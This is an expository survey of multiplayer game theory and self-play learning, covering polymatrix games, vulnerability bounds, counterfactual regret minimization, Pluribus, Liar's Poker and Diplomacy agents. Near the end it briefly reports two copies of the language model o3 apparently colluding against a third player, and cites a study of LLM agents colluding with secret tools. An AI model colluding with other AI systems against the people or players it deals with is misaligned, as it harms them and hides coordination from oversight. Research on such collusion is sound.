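Ganzfried proposes a compromise called safe equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the others behave rationally with some stated probability and may do anything otherwise. In the stag hunt, suppose a hunter believes the partner will hunt stag with probability r and will otherwise do whatever is worst for the hunter. Hunting stag then earns 4r on average and hunting hare earns 3, so the hunter should choose stag only if r is above 3/4. A safe equilibrium exists for every choice of these probabilities, but computing one is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. A developer also has to estimate the probabilities from what is known about the other players, because the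 theory doesn't specify them.

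## Many-player games in which the guarantee survives

An agent can keep its guaranteed minimum payoff even when a game has more than two players. Suppose three people play Rock-Paper-Scissors together. Each chooses one move and plays it against both of the others, and every win takes a point from the loser. Someone who picks each move a third of the time averages zero against each opponent, even if the two opponents collude. This is also each player's strategy in the game's only equilibrium, so players who each learned an equilibrium strategy separately would still be in equilibrium when they played together. The majority vote game also has three players and payoffs that add up to zero, but two opponents can take half a point per round from the third. The guarantee fails there because each player's payoff depends on the others' actions in a different way.

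### Payoffs that split into pairs

Three-way Rock-Paper-Scissors is a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games:

uᵢ(a) = the sum of uᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) over the other players j.

Each player must use the same action in all of its two-player games. Some pairs may have no game between them.

In a polymatrix game, when one opponent switches actions, the effect on a player's payoff does not depend on what a third player is doing. The majority vote game is not polymatrix. If a player and one opponent both choose 0, the other opponent's switch from 0 to 1 raises the player's payoff from 0 to 1/2. If the first opponent chooses 1 instead, the same switch lowers the player's payoff from 1/2 to −1.

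A polymatrix game can be constant-sum as a whole even if its two-player games are not. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with evaders and inspectors. Each evader picks an exit, and each inspector watches one exit in their own area. An inspector earns a point for every evader caught, and an evader who gets through earns a point, so the total always equals the number of evaders. The two-player games are not constant-sum, because an evader's and an inspector's payoffs add up to one point only if the evader picks an exit in that inspector's area. However, the paper proves that one can always rewrite the two-player games so that each is constant-sum and every player's total stays the same.

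### Why no-regret learning reaches an equilibrium

In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the marginal strategies of a coarse correlated equilibrium always form a Nash equilibrium, although in general they need not form an equilibrium. Suppose n players each have average regret of at most e. Let Wᵢ be player i's average payoff in training, and let x be the list of marginal strategies.

1. A fixed action's average payoff is a sum over pairs, and each term depends only on how often that one opponent played each action. Any correlation among the opponents therefore makes no difference. The action would earn the same against their marginal strategies.
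2. Low regret then means that no action earns player i more than Wᵢ + e against the others' marginal strategies.
3. The total payoff is constant, so the Wᵢ add up to the same number as the payoffs uᵢ(x) that the players get when all use their marginal strategies.
4. Adding step 2 over all players shows that their possible gains from deviating from x total at most n × e. None of these gains is negative, so no single player can gain more than n × e.

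With two players, this is the earlier result for zero-sum games. With four players and an average regret of 0.01, the marginal strategies form a 0.04-equilibrium. Linear programming can also find an exact equilibrium directly, so these games do not have the computational difficulty of general three-player games.

Later work extends the result to games with many steps, in which actions affect the situation players face next. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves that marginal strategies still form an equilibrium if a single player controls the next step in each situation. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) covers learning methods whose latest strategies converge, so a developer doesn't need to average strategies over all of training. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) studies this convergence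 in games with many steps.

### Equilibrium without a floor

Constant-sum polymatrix games satisfy the first premise, that training reaches an equilibrium, but they don't always satisfy the other two. Cai and colleagues show this with games of heads and tails.

In one game, players A, B and C each choose heads or tails. A wants to match B, B wants to match C, and C wants to match A. In each pair, the player who wants a match wins a point from the other if they match and loses one if they don't. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose heads or for all three to choose tails, and everyone earns 0 in both cases. If A plays tails from the second equilibrium while B and C play heads from the first, C loses 2.

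In another game, A can only choose heads. A wins a point from B if their choices match and loses one to B otherwise. B likewise wins a point from C if they match and loses one otherwise. In one equilibrium, A and C choose heads, B chooses tails, and C earns 1. But C's strategy secures only −1, since B could switch to heads without lowering its own payoff. C could secure 0 by flipping a coin, but no equilibrium includes that strategy, because B would respond with tails and C would then do better with heads.

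MacQueen and Wright give a more worrying example called Offense-Defense. A target can relax or defend, and two attackers can each attack either the target or the other attacker. Attacking the target takes b points from it if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. An attacker that attacks the target is also exposed, and loses b points to the other attacker if the other attacks it. The table lists the payoffs of the target, the first attacker and the second attacker.

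| Attackers' choices | Target relaxes | Target defends |
|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First attacks target, second attacks first | −b, 0, b | 0, −b, b |
| Both attack target | −2b, b, b | 0, 0, 0 |

If the target relaxes while the attackers fight each other, the game is in equilibrium. An attacker who turned on the target alone would win b from it but lose b to the other attacker, so it would gain nothing. The target earns 0 whether it relaxes or defends, so self-play that settled on this equilibrium would show it no benefit from defending. But if both attackers turn on the relaxed target, each gains b and the target loses 2b, whereas defending would have secured it 0.

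### Subgame stability

The relaxed target is safe only while the attackers restrain each other. If the target and one attacker played their two-player game alone, the attacker could gain b by attacking. MacQueen and Wright define a second property that limits such gains. A list of strategies is subgame stable to within g if no player could gain more than g by deviating in any one of the two-player games, considered separately. The equilibrium in Offense-Defense is stable only to within b, while the equilibrium of three-way Rock-Paper-Scissors is stable to within 0.

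Few real games split exactly into pairs, so a second number, d, measures how far a game is from doing so. A game is within d of a constant-sum polymatrix game if some such game gives every player a payoff within d of the real one for every combination of actions. Suppose also that the nearby game is subgame stable to within g at all its approximate equilibria, specifically those where no one can gain more than 2 × n × d by deviating. Then a player who uses its marginal strategy from no-regret self-play has a vulnerability of at most

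(n − 1)g + 2d,

whatever the other players do. With six players, g = 0.02 and d = 0.01, the player loses at most 0.12 compared with what the marginal strategies earn together.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Replace the real payoffs with those of the nearby polymatrix game. This changes the player's original payoff and its worst-case payoff by at most d each, which gives the 2d.
2. In the polymatrix game, each opponent affects the player only through their own two-player game. The most harm the opponents can do together is therefore the sum of what each can do separately.
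3. Each two-player game is constant-sum, so whatever an opponent takes from the player there, the opponent gains. Subgame stability limits this gain to g.
4. There are at most n − 1 opponents, so the total is at most (n − 1)g.

Step 2 also removes the advantage that shared randomness gave teammates in the three-penny game. In Offense-Defense, where n = 3, g = b and d = 0, the bound is 2b, which is exactly what the target loses.

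### Leduc poker and a toy Hanabi game

A game that is far from polymatrix as a whole may still be close to it for the strategies that players actually learn. In Bad Card, also from MacQueen and Wright, one player holds a bad card and two hold good ones. If the player with the bad card stays in, it wins only when both others fold, so its payoff depends on the combination of their actions. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and once the players stop doing it, the game becomes an exact constant-sum polymatrix game. MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a second version of the bound, which measures d and g only on strategies that self-play can produce. This version protects a player only against others who also learned by self-play, possibly with different algorithms.

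They tested this version in three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player and one shared card. They trained 900 sets of strategies with CFR+, a faster form of counterfactual regret minimization, starting from slightly different random settings, and divided them into 30 groups of 30. For each group, a program searched for a constant-sum polymatrix game that fitted the learned strategies. It alternated between finding each strategy's best response in every two-player game and adjusting those games' payoffs to bring them closer to the real ones and make the best responses less profitable.

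Across the 30 groups, d averaged 0.009 and g averaged 0.004. The formula therefore bounds vulnerability at 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 chips per hand. To measure the actual vulnerability, MacQueen and Wright played the strategies in each group against one another. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times the measured values, with an average of 2.51, so the real loss was roughly 0.01 chips per hand. They conjecture that Texas hold'em has a similar structure.

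The test was fairly easy to pass because strategies from the same algorithm resembled one another. The most different pair in any group scored 0.26 on a scale where 0 means that two sets of strategies lead to the same outcomes equally often and 1 means that they share no outcomes. The results do not cover human players or programs trained to exploit CFR+.

The experiment also corrected an older result. Research from 2010 found that a player could still gain 0.130 by deviating after 100 million rounds of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in this game, which suggested that self-play ended well away from an equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright found a gain of at most 0.013 after 1,000 rounds of CFR+, and at most 0.017 after 10,000 rounds of ordinary CFR. However, this doesn't generalize to all small poker games. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer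 Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) ran ordinary CFR on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards. The strategies came very close to an equilibrium within several hundred rounds, then moved significantly further away as training continued.

For contrast, MacQueen and Wright tried a toy version of Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals, and everyone scores 1 if both of the other players then choose the action that fits the hand. Separate training runs settled on opposite meanings for the signals, so players from different runs could lose their entire payoff. The program found d = 0.5 and g close to 0, for a bound of 1, which matches the loss. It got the low g by giving every outcome a payoff of 0.5, which leaves nobody anything to gain. (The paper's main text describes both numbers as much higher than in Leduc, but its appendix shows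 that this is true only of d.)

### Changing strategy during play

Poker programs often calculate a strategy for the whole game in advance and then recalculate the part they have reached. In two-player zero-sum games, established methods do this without making the program more exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prove a weaker, conditional result for three or more independent players. They measure how much any single player could gain by deviating, and show that a recalculation raises this figure by at most the sum of four terms:

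- what the recalculating player could have gained by changing its old strategy in this part of the game
- how far its new strategy falls short of that gain
- how much the opponents could gain there, by responding to the new strategy, over what the old one gave them
- how much the total payoff of all players can change, which is zero in a constant-sum game.

The third term must include every opponent. In one of the paper's examples, the recalculating player moves a point from one opponent to another. The first opponent can then gain by deviating, but only the check on the second detects the change.

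A program can calculate such a bound after each update and keep its old strategy if the bound is too high. In three-player Kuhn poker, 29% of updates by a standard method raised the possible gain by more than 0.02 antes, compared with 2% in Leduc. The check rejected all of these updates. It accepted 41% of all updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, while the recalculation took almost three hours.

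This keeps the strategies about as close to equilibrium as they were before, but an equilibrium need not guarantee a minimum payoff. Li and Huang also report that three-player Kuhn poker as a whole is at least 1 away from any constant-sum polymatrix game, so the 2d term in the vulnerability bound is at least 2 chips, the most a player can lose in a hand. A useful bound for Kuhn poker would therefore have to cover only learned strategies, as in Leduc poker.

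### Two teams

A game with many players can also reduce to two sides. If two teams have opposite payoffs, and each team's members share everything they know and plan together, each team acts as a single player and the minimax theorem applies. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason self-play worked in Dota 2, a video game between two teams. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) notes that the reduction relies on teammates having identical payoffs.

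*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) models teammates with private information, such as bridge partners who cannot see each other's cards, as one coordinator who forgets one member's information when choosing for another. The game is still two-player and zero-sum, so an equilibrium guarantees the team a minimum payoff, provided the coordinator can randomize over complete plans. If teammates choose their strategies independently, computing an equilibrium becomes hard again, even when each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games, according to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024).

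The guarantee applies only to the team as a whole. It covers five agents that trained together when they face unfamiliar opponents, but one of those agents may still do badly with four unfamiliar teammates, for the same reason that Hanabi agents do.

### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

Training could instead aim for strategies from which no group of players would want to deviate together. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) defines several such equilibria. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. A t-strong equilibrium requires this only for coalitions of up to t players.

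Such equilibria often don't exist. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both suspects to accuse each other, but both would gain by switching to silence together. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, therefore look for the joint distribution that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. Such a distribution always exists. With the prison terms used earlier, it has both suspects stay silent two thirds of the time and both accuse one third of the time. A suspect who always accused would save two thirds of a year on average, and so would each suspect if both always stayed silent. No other distribution brings the larger of these gains below two thirds of a year.

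In a constant-sum game, a low coalition gain also guarantees each player a minimum payoff. One player's loss equals the others' total gain, so if no coalition can gain more than v per member, the others can take at most (n − 1)v from that player. In Offense-Defense, v is 0 when the target defends and the attackers fight each other, so requiring a low coalition gain would reject the relaxed equilibrium. In the majority vote game, v cannot be 0, because two players can always gain at a third's expense.

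Finding such a distribution is hard in general. Liu and colleagues propose a method that is fast only when few players' actions interact. They draw a graph that links two players whenever both affect the same player's payoff, and the computing time grows exponentially with how far this graph is from a tree. They prove that, under a standard assumption, no method can avoid this exponential growth.

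### What a developer would need to know

To use these results, a developer first needs to know how much the players' total payoff can vary. If it can vary by T, then d is at least T/(2n), because adjusting each of the n payoffs by at most d must make the total the same in every outcome. The vulnerability bound is therefore at least T/n, which is T divided equally among the players. In the toy Hanabi game, T is 3 and each share is 1, a player's whole payoff. The bound can therefore guarantee little where agents mainly create or destroy value together, as in trade or shared projects.

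The developer also needs to know whether an agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each counterpart. It may be if the agent deals with each counterpart separately, but not in an auction, where a rival's higher bid matters only if nobody else has bid higher still. Even if payoffs do add up this way, some counterparts may leave the agent alone only because they are busy with each other, as in Offense-Defense.

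Checking this requires every player's payoffs, not just the agent's own. MacQueen and Wright's linear program for calculating d covers every combination of strategies, and ten players with ten strategies each have ten billion combinations. Their method for learned strategies uses a sample instead, but the developer then has to know how the other agents were trained, or at least have examples of how they play.

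## What multiplayer poker agents achieved

Poker is the strongest evidence that self-play can produce a good many-player strategy even without a theoretical guarantee. In 2019, a program that had learned only by playing against itself beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. No known theorem shows that self-play reaches an equilibrium of this game, or that an equilibrium strategy would secure a decent minimum payoff.

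In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and all players share five more, which appear over four rounds of betting. Two players must bet before they see their cards. The larger of these bets is the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds at a six-player table loses 250 mbb per hand.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

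Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action, which works for a single choice. Poker involves too many choices to treat each complete strategy as one action, so counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) runs regret matching separately at every decision point.

Take two-player Kuhn poker with three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in one chip and gets a card. Player 1 has bet another chip, and player 2 holds the 2 and must call or fold. Suppose that player 1 currently bets half the time with any card, and player 2 calls half the time. One round of CFR then works like this:

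1. Weight each hand that player 1 might hold by the probability that the deal and player 1's own choices lead to this point. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 1 bets half the time, so the 1 and the 3 each get a weight of 1/12.
2. Value each action. Folding loses one chip in both cases, for a value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the 1 and loses two against the 3, for a value of 0.
3. Subtract the value of the current mixture, which is −1/12. Calling gets a regret of +1/12 and folding −1/12.
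4. Add these to the running totals and play actions in proportion to their positive totals. Player 2 now always calls.

Suppose player 1 next switches to always betting with the 3 and never with the 1. Folding is then worth −1/6 and calling −1/3, so the regret for folding rises by 1/6 and the regret for calling stays the same. Both regrets now total 1/12, so player 2 goes back to calling half the time.

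In general, the value of a decision point I to player i is

v(I) = the sum of π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h, z) × uᵢ(z) over every ending z that can follow I.

Here h is the actual situation at I, including the hidden cards, from which play reaches z. The first factor is the probability that the deal and all the other players' choices produce h, the second is the probability of reaching z from h, and the third is player i's payoff. The first factor leaves out player i's own choices, so CFR keeps learning about situations that the player currently avoids.

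### What CFR ensures with more players

Low regret at every decision point adds up to low regret for the whole game, with any number of players. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gives the bound on average regret after T rounds as

Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs, N the number of its decision points and A the largest number of actions at any of them. In two-player Kuhn poker this is about 34/√T, so a million rounds ensure an average regret below 0.034 chips. The record of everyone's play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, though this doesn't tell a developer which single strategy to deploy.

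Gibson proved that CFR eliminates iteratively dominated actions, including those that become dominated only after players drop other actions, if two conditions hold. First, decision points where no action has positive regret must become rare, because CFR chooses arbitrarily there. Second, the other players must keep reaching the decision point where the dominated action is available, because otherwise its regrets barely change. Gibson could not prove that the first condition always holds, but found that decision points without positive regret became rare in two simplified versions of three-player hold'em.

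The average strategy has a weaker guarantee, because it can be strictly dominated even when no player has any regret. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. Choosing C always earns 3, while choosing A or B earns 4 if the other player makes the same choice and 0 otherwise. If the players alternate together between A and B, they always earn 4 and have no regret. But each player's average strategy is an even mix of A and B, which earns at most 2, so C strictly dominates it. Gibson describes a similar example and recommends using the latest strategy instead of the average when there are more than two players.

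### Three-player agents

Three-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 5 × 10¹⁷ decision points. Developers therefore simplify the game by treating similar hands as identical, which is called abstraction. CFR's guarantees then apply only to the simplified game.

*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) reports the first large test. The best agent sorted hands into only 16 groups in each betting round. It won both three-player events of the 2009 Computer Poker Competition, earning 319 mbb per hand, and a variant came second with 299.

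Gibson's program won both three-player events in 2012. It made its finest distinctions only in the 0.023% of betting sequences that came up most often or had the most chips at stake. In the total-earnings event it won 28 mbb per hand (95% confidence interval ±5), while the other three finalists lost. When Gibson retrained the program and kept the latest strategy instead of the average one, five days of training gave better results than 20 days had before, and used half the memory.

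These competitions compared programs with one another, so they did not show whether the same approach would work against skilled people in games with more players and unrestricted bets.

### How Pluribus works

Pluribus, a six-player poker program, was the first to beat top professionals at a major game with more than two sides. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm, aimed for a program that consistently beats human opponents, including the best, rather than for an equilibrium. They argue that equilibria have too many shortcomings outside two-player zero-sum games, and that no other solution concept convincingly overcomes them.

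Pluribus first computed a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. It started from random play, used no human games and improved through a form of CFR. Play in the early rounds is mostly bad, so in the first part of training Pluribus weighted each round by its number. Under this weighting, the first round's share of the total after T rounds is 2/(T(T + 1)) instead of 1/T. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

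The blueprint is coarse because it includes between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and groups similar hands together in later rounds. Pluribus therefore follows it only in the first betting round and then searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress.

Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach. In poker, a position has no fixed score, because its value depends on how the players chose their actions on the way there. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. If that player's program assumes that the opponent will choose each move a third of the time, every move scores 0, and always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy, even though the opponent could switch to paper.

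Pluribus lets every player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand at the point where its search stops looking ahead. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it biased toward folding, calling and raising respectively. An unbalanced strategy then scores badly because some opponent can choose a continuation that punishes it. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets reveal less about its actual hand.

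This search has no known guarantee with six players. When Li and Huang tested recalculations in small games, some moved play further from equilibrium. Pluribus ran on two processors and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing against itself.

### The matches

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the first, five professionals played against one copy of Pluribus. Thirteen professionals took part over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second, one professional at a time played against five copies. Facebook AI (2019), the laboratory where Brown worked, also reports a result for Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best six-player no-limit player in the world. He played after Brown and Sandholm submitted the final version of their paper.

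| Match | Hands | Result (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | Pluribus won 48 | 25 |
| Darren Elias, five copies | 5,000 | Elias lost 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson, five copies | 5,000 | Ferguson lost 25 | 20 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | They lost 32 | 15 |
| Linus Loeliger, five copies | 5,000 | Loeliger lost 5 | 10 |

The match with one copy shows how well Pluribus's strategy does against players who did not train with it. A win rate of 48 mbb is very high against these opponents, but the standard error is large. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb.

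The matches with five copies are closer to a test of equilibrium, because they show whether one skilled player can gain by departing from the strategy everyone else uses. Elias and Ferguson did not gain, and Loeliger's result is consistent with a small loss or a small gain.

All these figures are corrected for luck using AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of how much the cards helped or hurt. According to Facebook AI, the correction does not bias the result and reduces the number of hands needed about tenfold. *Playing the Player* (2025), which describes a program meant to exploit opponents' habits, calls the trial's results contentious because Pluribus lost chips overall before the correction. That loss is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the uncorrected standard error over 10,000 hands would be around 80 mbb, and a player with a true advantage of 48 mbb would still finish behind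 about one time in four.

### What the matches did not test

Pluribus did not face opponents who were working together. In the first format, the professionals played under aliases and did not know who else was at the table. In the second, the copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude, because the program does not adapt and has no information about who its opponents are.

Colluders could gain a lot of information. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, a player who sees only its own card knows that each opponent holds one of the three other cards. Two players who show each other their cards narrow the third player's card to two possibilities. They can also have only the player with the better hand call a bet, which saves a chip whenever both would otherwise have called.

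The professionals also had limited time to adapt, playing about 3,800 hands each on average in the first format. Facebook AI considers several days and thousands of hands enough time to search for weaknesses, and players kept the same aliases so that they could track one another's habits. But Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after playing against them more. They suggest that this happened because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium, which is also true of Pluribus's training.

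The matches also did not include a program trained to exploit Pluribus. Wang and colleagues could attack KataGo because it was public, but Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code because people play poker for money. Pluribus's victories show that its strategy was profitable against strong professionals in 2019. Like KataGo's victories, they do not establish an upper bound on its losses to a trained attacker.

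### Why self-play may suit poker

One likely reason is that players fold early. In three-player self-play, Abou Risk and Szafron found that 52% to 70% of hands were down to two players before any shared card appeared, depending on the program. Once only two players remain, the bets from those who folded stay in the pot as a fixed amount, so the rest of the hand is a two-player constant-sum game.

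This explanation is incomplete, because the cards the last two players hold depend on the earlier betting. Abou Risk and Szafron tested this by replacing their agents' play in common two-player situations with strategies they solved separately and in finer detail. To solve these situations, they had to assume which hands the remaining players would have. The table shows winnings in mbb per hand in a tournament among seven programs.

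| Agent | Original | Two-player parts, random hands assumed | Two-player parts, hands estimated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of hands per round | −47 | −21 | 8 |
| 16 groups of hands per round | 57 | 26 | 49 |

The replacements helped the cruder agent but made the better one worse, even though CFR is guaranteed to converge in these two-player situations. Solving a two-player ending is useful only if the three-player betting before it, which no theorem covers, has been modeled well.

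Poker also gives players little chance to cooperate, because the rules forbid it and players cannot negotiate during a hand. Facebook AI acknowledges that Pluribus's approach may fail in games where players have more opportunity to cooperate. However, banning collusion doesn't remove the incentive to collude, so the lack of cooperation explains success only when players follow the rules.

Trained players may also stay in a part of the game where each player's payoff is nearly the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games against each opponent. This happened in MacQueen and Wright's experiment with Leduc poker, but that experiment did not cover hold'em.

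Avoiding blunders may matter as much as any of this. In a two-player Kuhn poker tournament, Gibson entered a strategy that never chose an iteratively dominated action but otherwise played at random. On average, it did not lose to any of the three equilibrium strategies, and it earned more than they did across the tournament because it won more from the weakest player. It is unclear whether this carries over to hold'em, because the game is too large for anyone to identify its dominated actions beyond obvious cases such as folding the best possible hand.

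### Equilibria in slightly larger games

Researchers can now approximate equilibria in three-player games that exact methods cannot solve, though these games are still tiny. Ganzfried did this in 2026 for three-player Kuhn poker with more than four cards. His method begins with fictitious play, then adjusts all the players' strategies together to reduce the sum of what they could gain by deviating. Unlike regret matching, this second stage uses every player's payoffs. With the best version, no player could gain more than 0.0001 chips per hand by deviating. However, each player has only 20 decision points in the five-card game, and the method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in other games.

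### Liar's Poker

Liar's Poker is a useful comparison because nobody folds. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) studies a small version in which each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit occurs across all hands, and each must either bid higher or challenge. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each of them one unit if it was wrong.

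The program Solly learned by self-play, using a method that had succeeded in the two-player board game Stratego but has no convergence guarantee with three players. Against pairs of former Wall Street players with decades of experience, it won an average of 0.17 units per hand. But the match lasted only 100 hands and the standard error was 0.15 (p = 0.27), so the result is consistent with equal strength.

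Dewey and colleagues also trained exploiters against Solly, a test that Pluribus never had. An exploiter playing against two fixed copies of Solly won about 1 unit per round early in Solly's training and about 0.25 at the end. In the two-player game, an exploiter won 0.12. A successful bid earns two units in the three-player game and one in the two-player game, so Solly was about equally exploitable in both relative to the stakes. These figures are lower bounds, because a better exploiter might win more. Self-play made Solly much harder to exploit in a game that keeps all three players involved, but did not make it unexploitable.

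Another test placed Solly with two copies of the language model o3. Solly had won 9 units per 100 hands against a single copy, but against two it lost 3, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suspect a subtle form of collusion, since both copies bid honestly and each treats the other's bids as honest. One copy seems to have profited mostly from the other, because together they gained only 3 units. Even so, their shared way of playing eliminated Solly's profit without any agreement between them.

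### Language models at the table

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) put six language models at the same hold'em table for 5,000 hands, in ten sessions of 500. Gemini-3-flash won the most, at 318 mbb per hand, followed by Grok-4.1-fast at 279 and GPT-5-mini at 222. Results varied so much between sessions that the standard errors, roughly 130, 170 and 230, are too large to rank the three. These win rates are far above Pluribus's, but the opponents were other language models. Even the most active model voluntarily put money into only 23.7% of hands, so on average fewer than one and a half of the six players chose to enter a pot. Tables like this may therefore produce few pots contested by several players.

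Two-player tests give a better idea of skill. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 against a program that approximates equilibrium play. GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb per hand when given only the state of the game, and 57 when also given advice that expert players had written for each type of situation. That is strong play, but it doesn't show how the model would do against several opponents.

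The largest continuing competition, Game Arena, also has no games with three or more sides. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run it to rank language models on ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the games. Eight, including poker, have two players, and the other two have two teams.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies collusion directly. It uses Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game played by four language models, in which the last survivor scores 3 points and the runner-up scores 2. Two players can therefore both do well by outlasting the other two, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they would not have in an ordinary poker hand.

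## Diplomacy agents trained without human data

Poker's rules forbid players to cooperate, but Diplomacy players rarely do well without help from others. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same self-play method, called DORA, for a two-player version of the game and for the full seven-player game. In the two-player version, DORA beat some of the best human players. In the full game, it scored somewhat below an equal share when playing with programs that had learned from human games, and agents from two separate runs of DORA scored even lower when playing with each other.

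### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and can build more as it captures centres. A power that controls 18 centres wins.

Each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and then reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to another power. Fleets can carry armies across water. The game uses no dice or cards, so the orders alone determine the next position.

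*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example in which one player needs another's help to stop a third. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. All units are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a second French army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against Germany's one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille at the same time, the attack cancels the support, and both the French and German armies stay out of Burgundy.

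A support order must exactly match the move it supports. If an ally supports a move to Burgundy and the army goes elsewhere, the support is wasted. In no-press Diplomacy, which allows no messages, players can coordinate only through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that players propose alliances by supporting each other's units, and sometimes signal with impossible orders. For example, Russia might order an army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, to hint that France should attack England.

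### Why a constant-sum game requires cooperation

When a game ends without a winner, the studies of DORA divide one point among the players by sum-of-squares scoring. If player i controls Cᵢ centres, its score is

Cᵢ² / (the sum of Cⱼ² over all players j).

The scores always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and an equal share among the seven players is 1/7, or 14.3%. But two players can still both gain at a third's expense. For example, if three powers are left with 12, 11 and 11 centres, the first two can each take three centres from the third.

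| | First power | Second power | Third power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres before | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Score before | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| Centres after | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Score after | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Both allies gain 13 percentage points, but they first have to settle which province to attack, whose unit attacks and whose supports. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that each way of settling this can be a separate equilibrium, as in the coordination game.

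### Programs that started from human games

Earlier programs avoided this problem by imitating people first. Paquette and colleagues collected about 156,000 human games and trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the players' orders. They then trained a copy further by self-play, rewarding it for capturing supply centres and for its final result.

The two versions had similar ratings, but the self-play version gave other powers less effective support. It gave a larger share of its support orders to other powers' units, 9.1% compared with 7.4% before self-play, but only 5.3% of those orders were effective, compared with 10.2% before. A support order counted as effective if the other power's attack or defence would have failed without it. Effective support for other powers therefore fell from about 0.75% of all support orders to about 0.5%.

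Anthony and colleagues improved on DipNet with best-response policy iteration, which also starts from a network that imitates people:

1. The program samples several possible sets of orders for each player.
2. It tests each set against sampled orders for the other six players, using a network that predicts the final result, and picks the best.
3. It plays many games this way, then trains its networks to predict the chosen orders and the results.
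4. It repeats the process with the improved networks.

The strongest version of Anthony and colleagues' agent samples the other players' orders from all its earlier networks, as in fictitious play. The researchers compared agents by playing one copy of one against six copies of another, giving a win one point and splitting the point equally among the survivors of unfinished games. Their agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of their agent. But the agents were still exploitable, and the best program built to beat them won 48%.

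The next program, SearchBot, was the first to reach human level at no-press Diplomacy (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*). It too was first trained to imitate human games, but it also searches during play. Each turn, it lists the most likely orders for every power and runs regret matching for all seven players at once, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation network afterwards. It then chooses its own orders from the result. In 116 anonymous games on a popular website, its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Two leading human players tried to exploit it in 35 games against six copies, but their average score was 5.7%.

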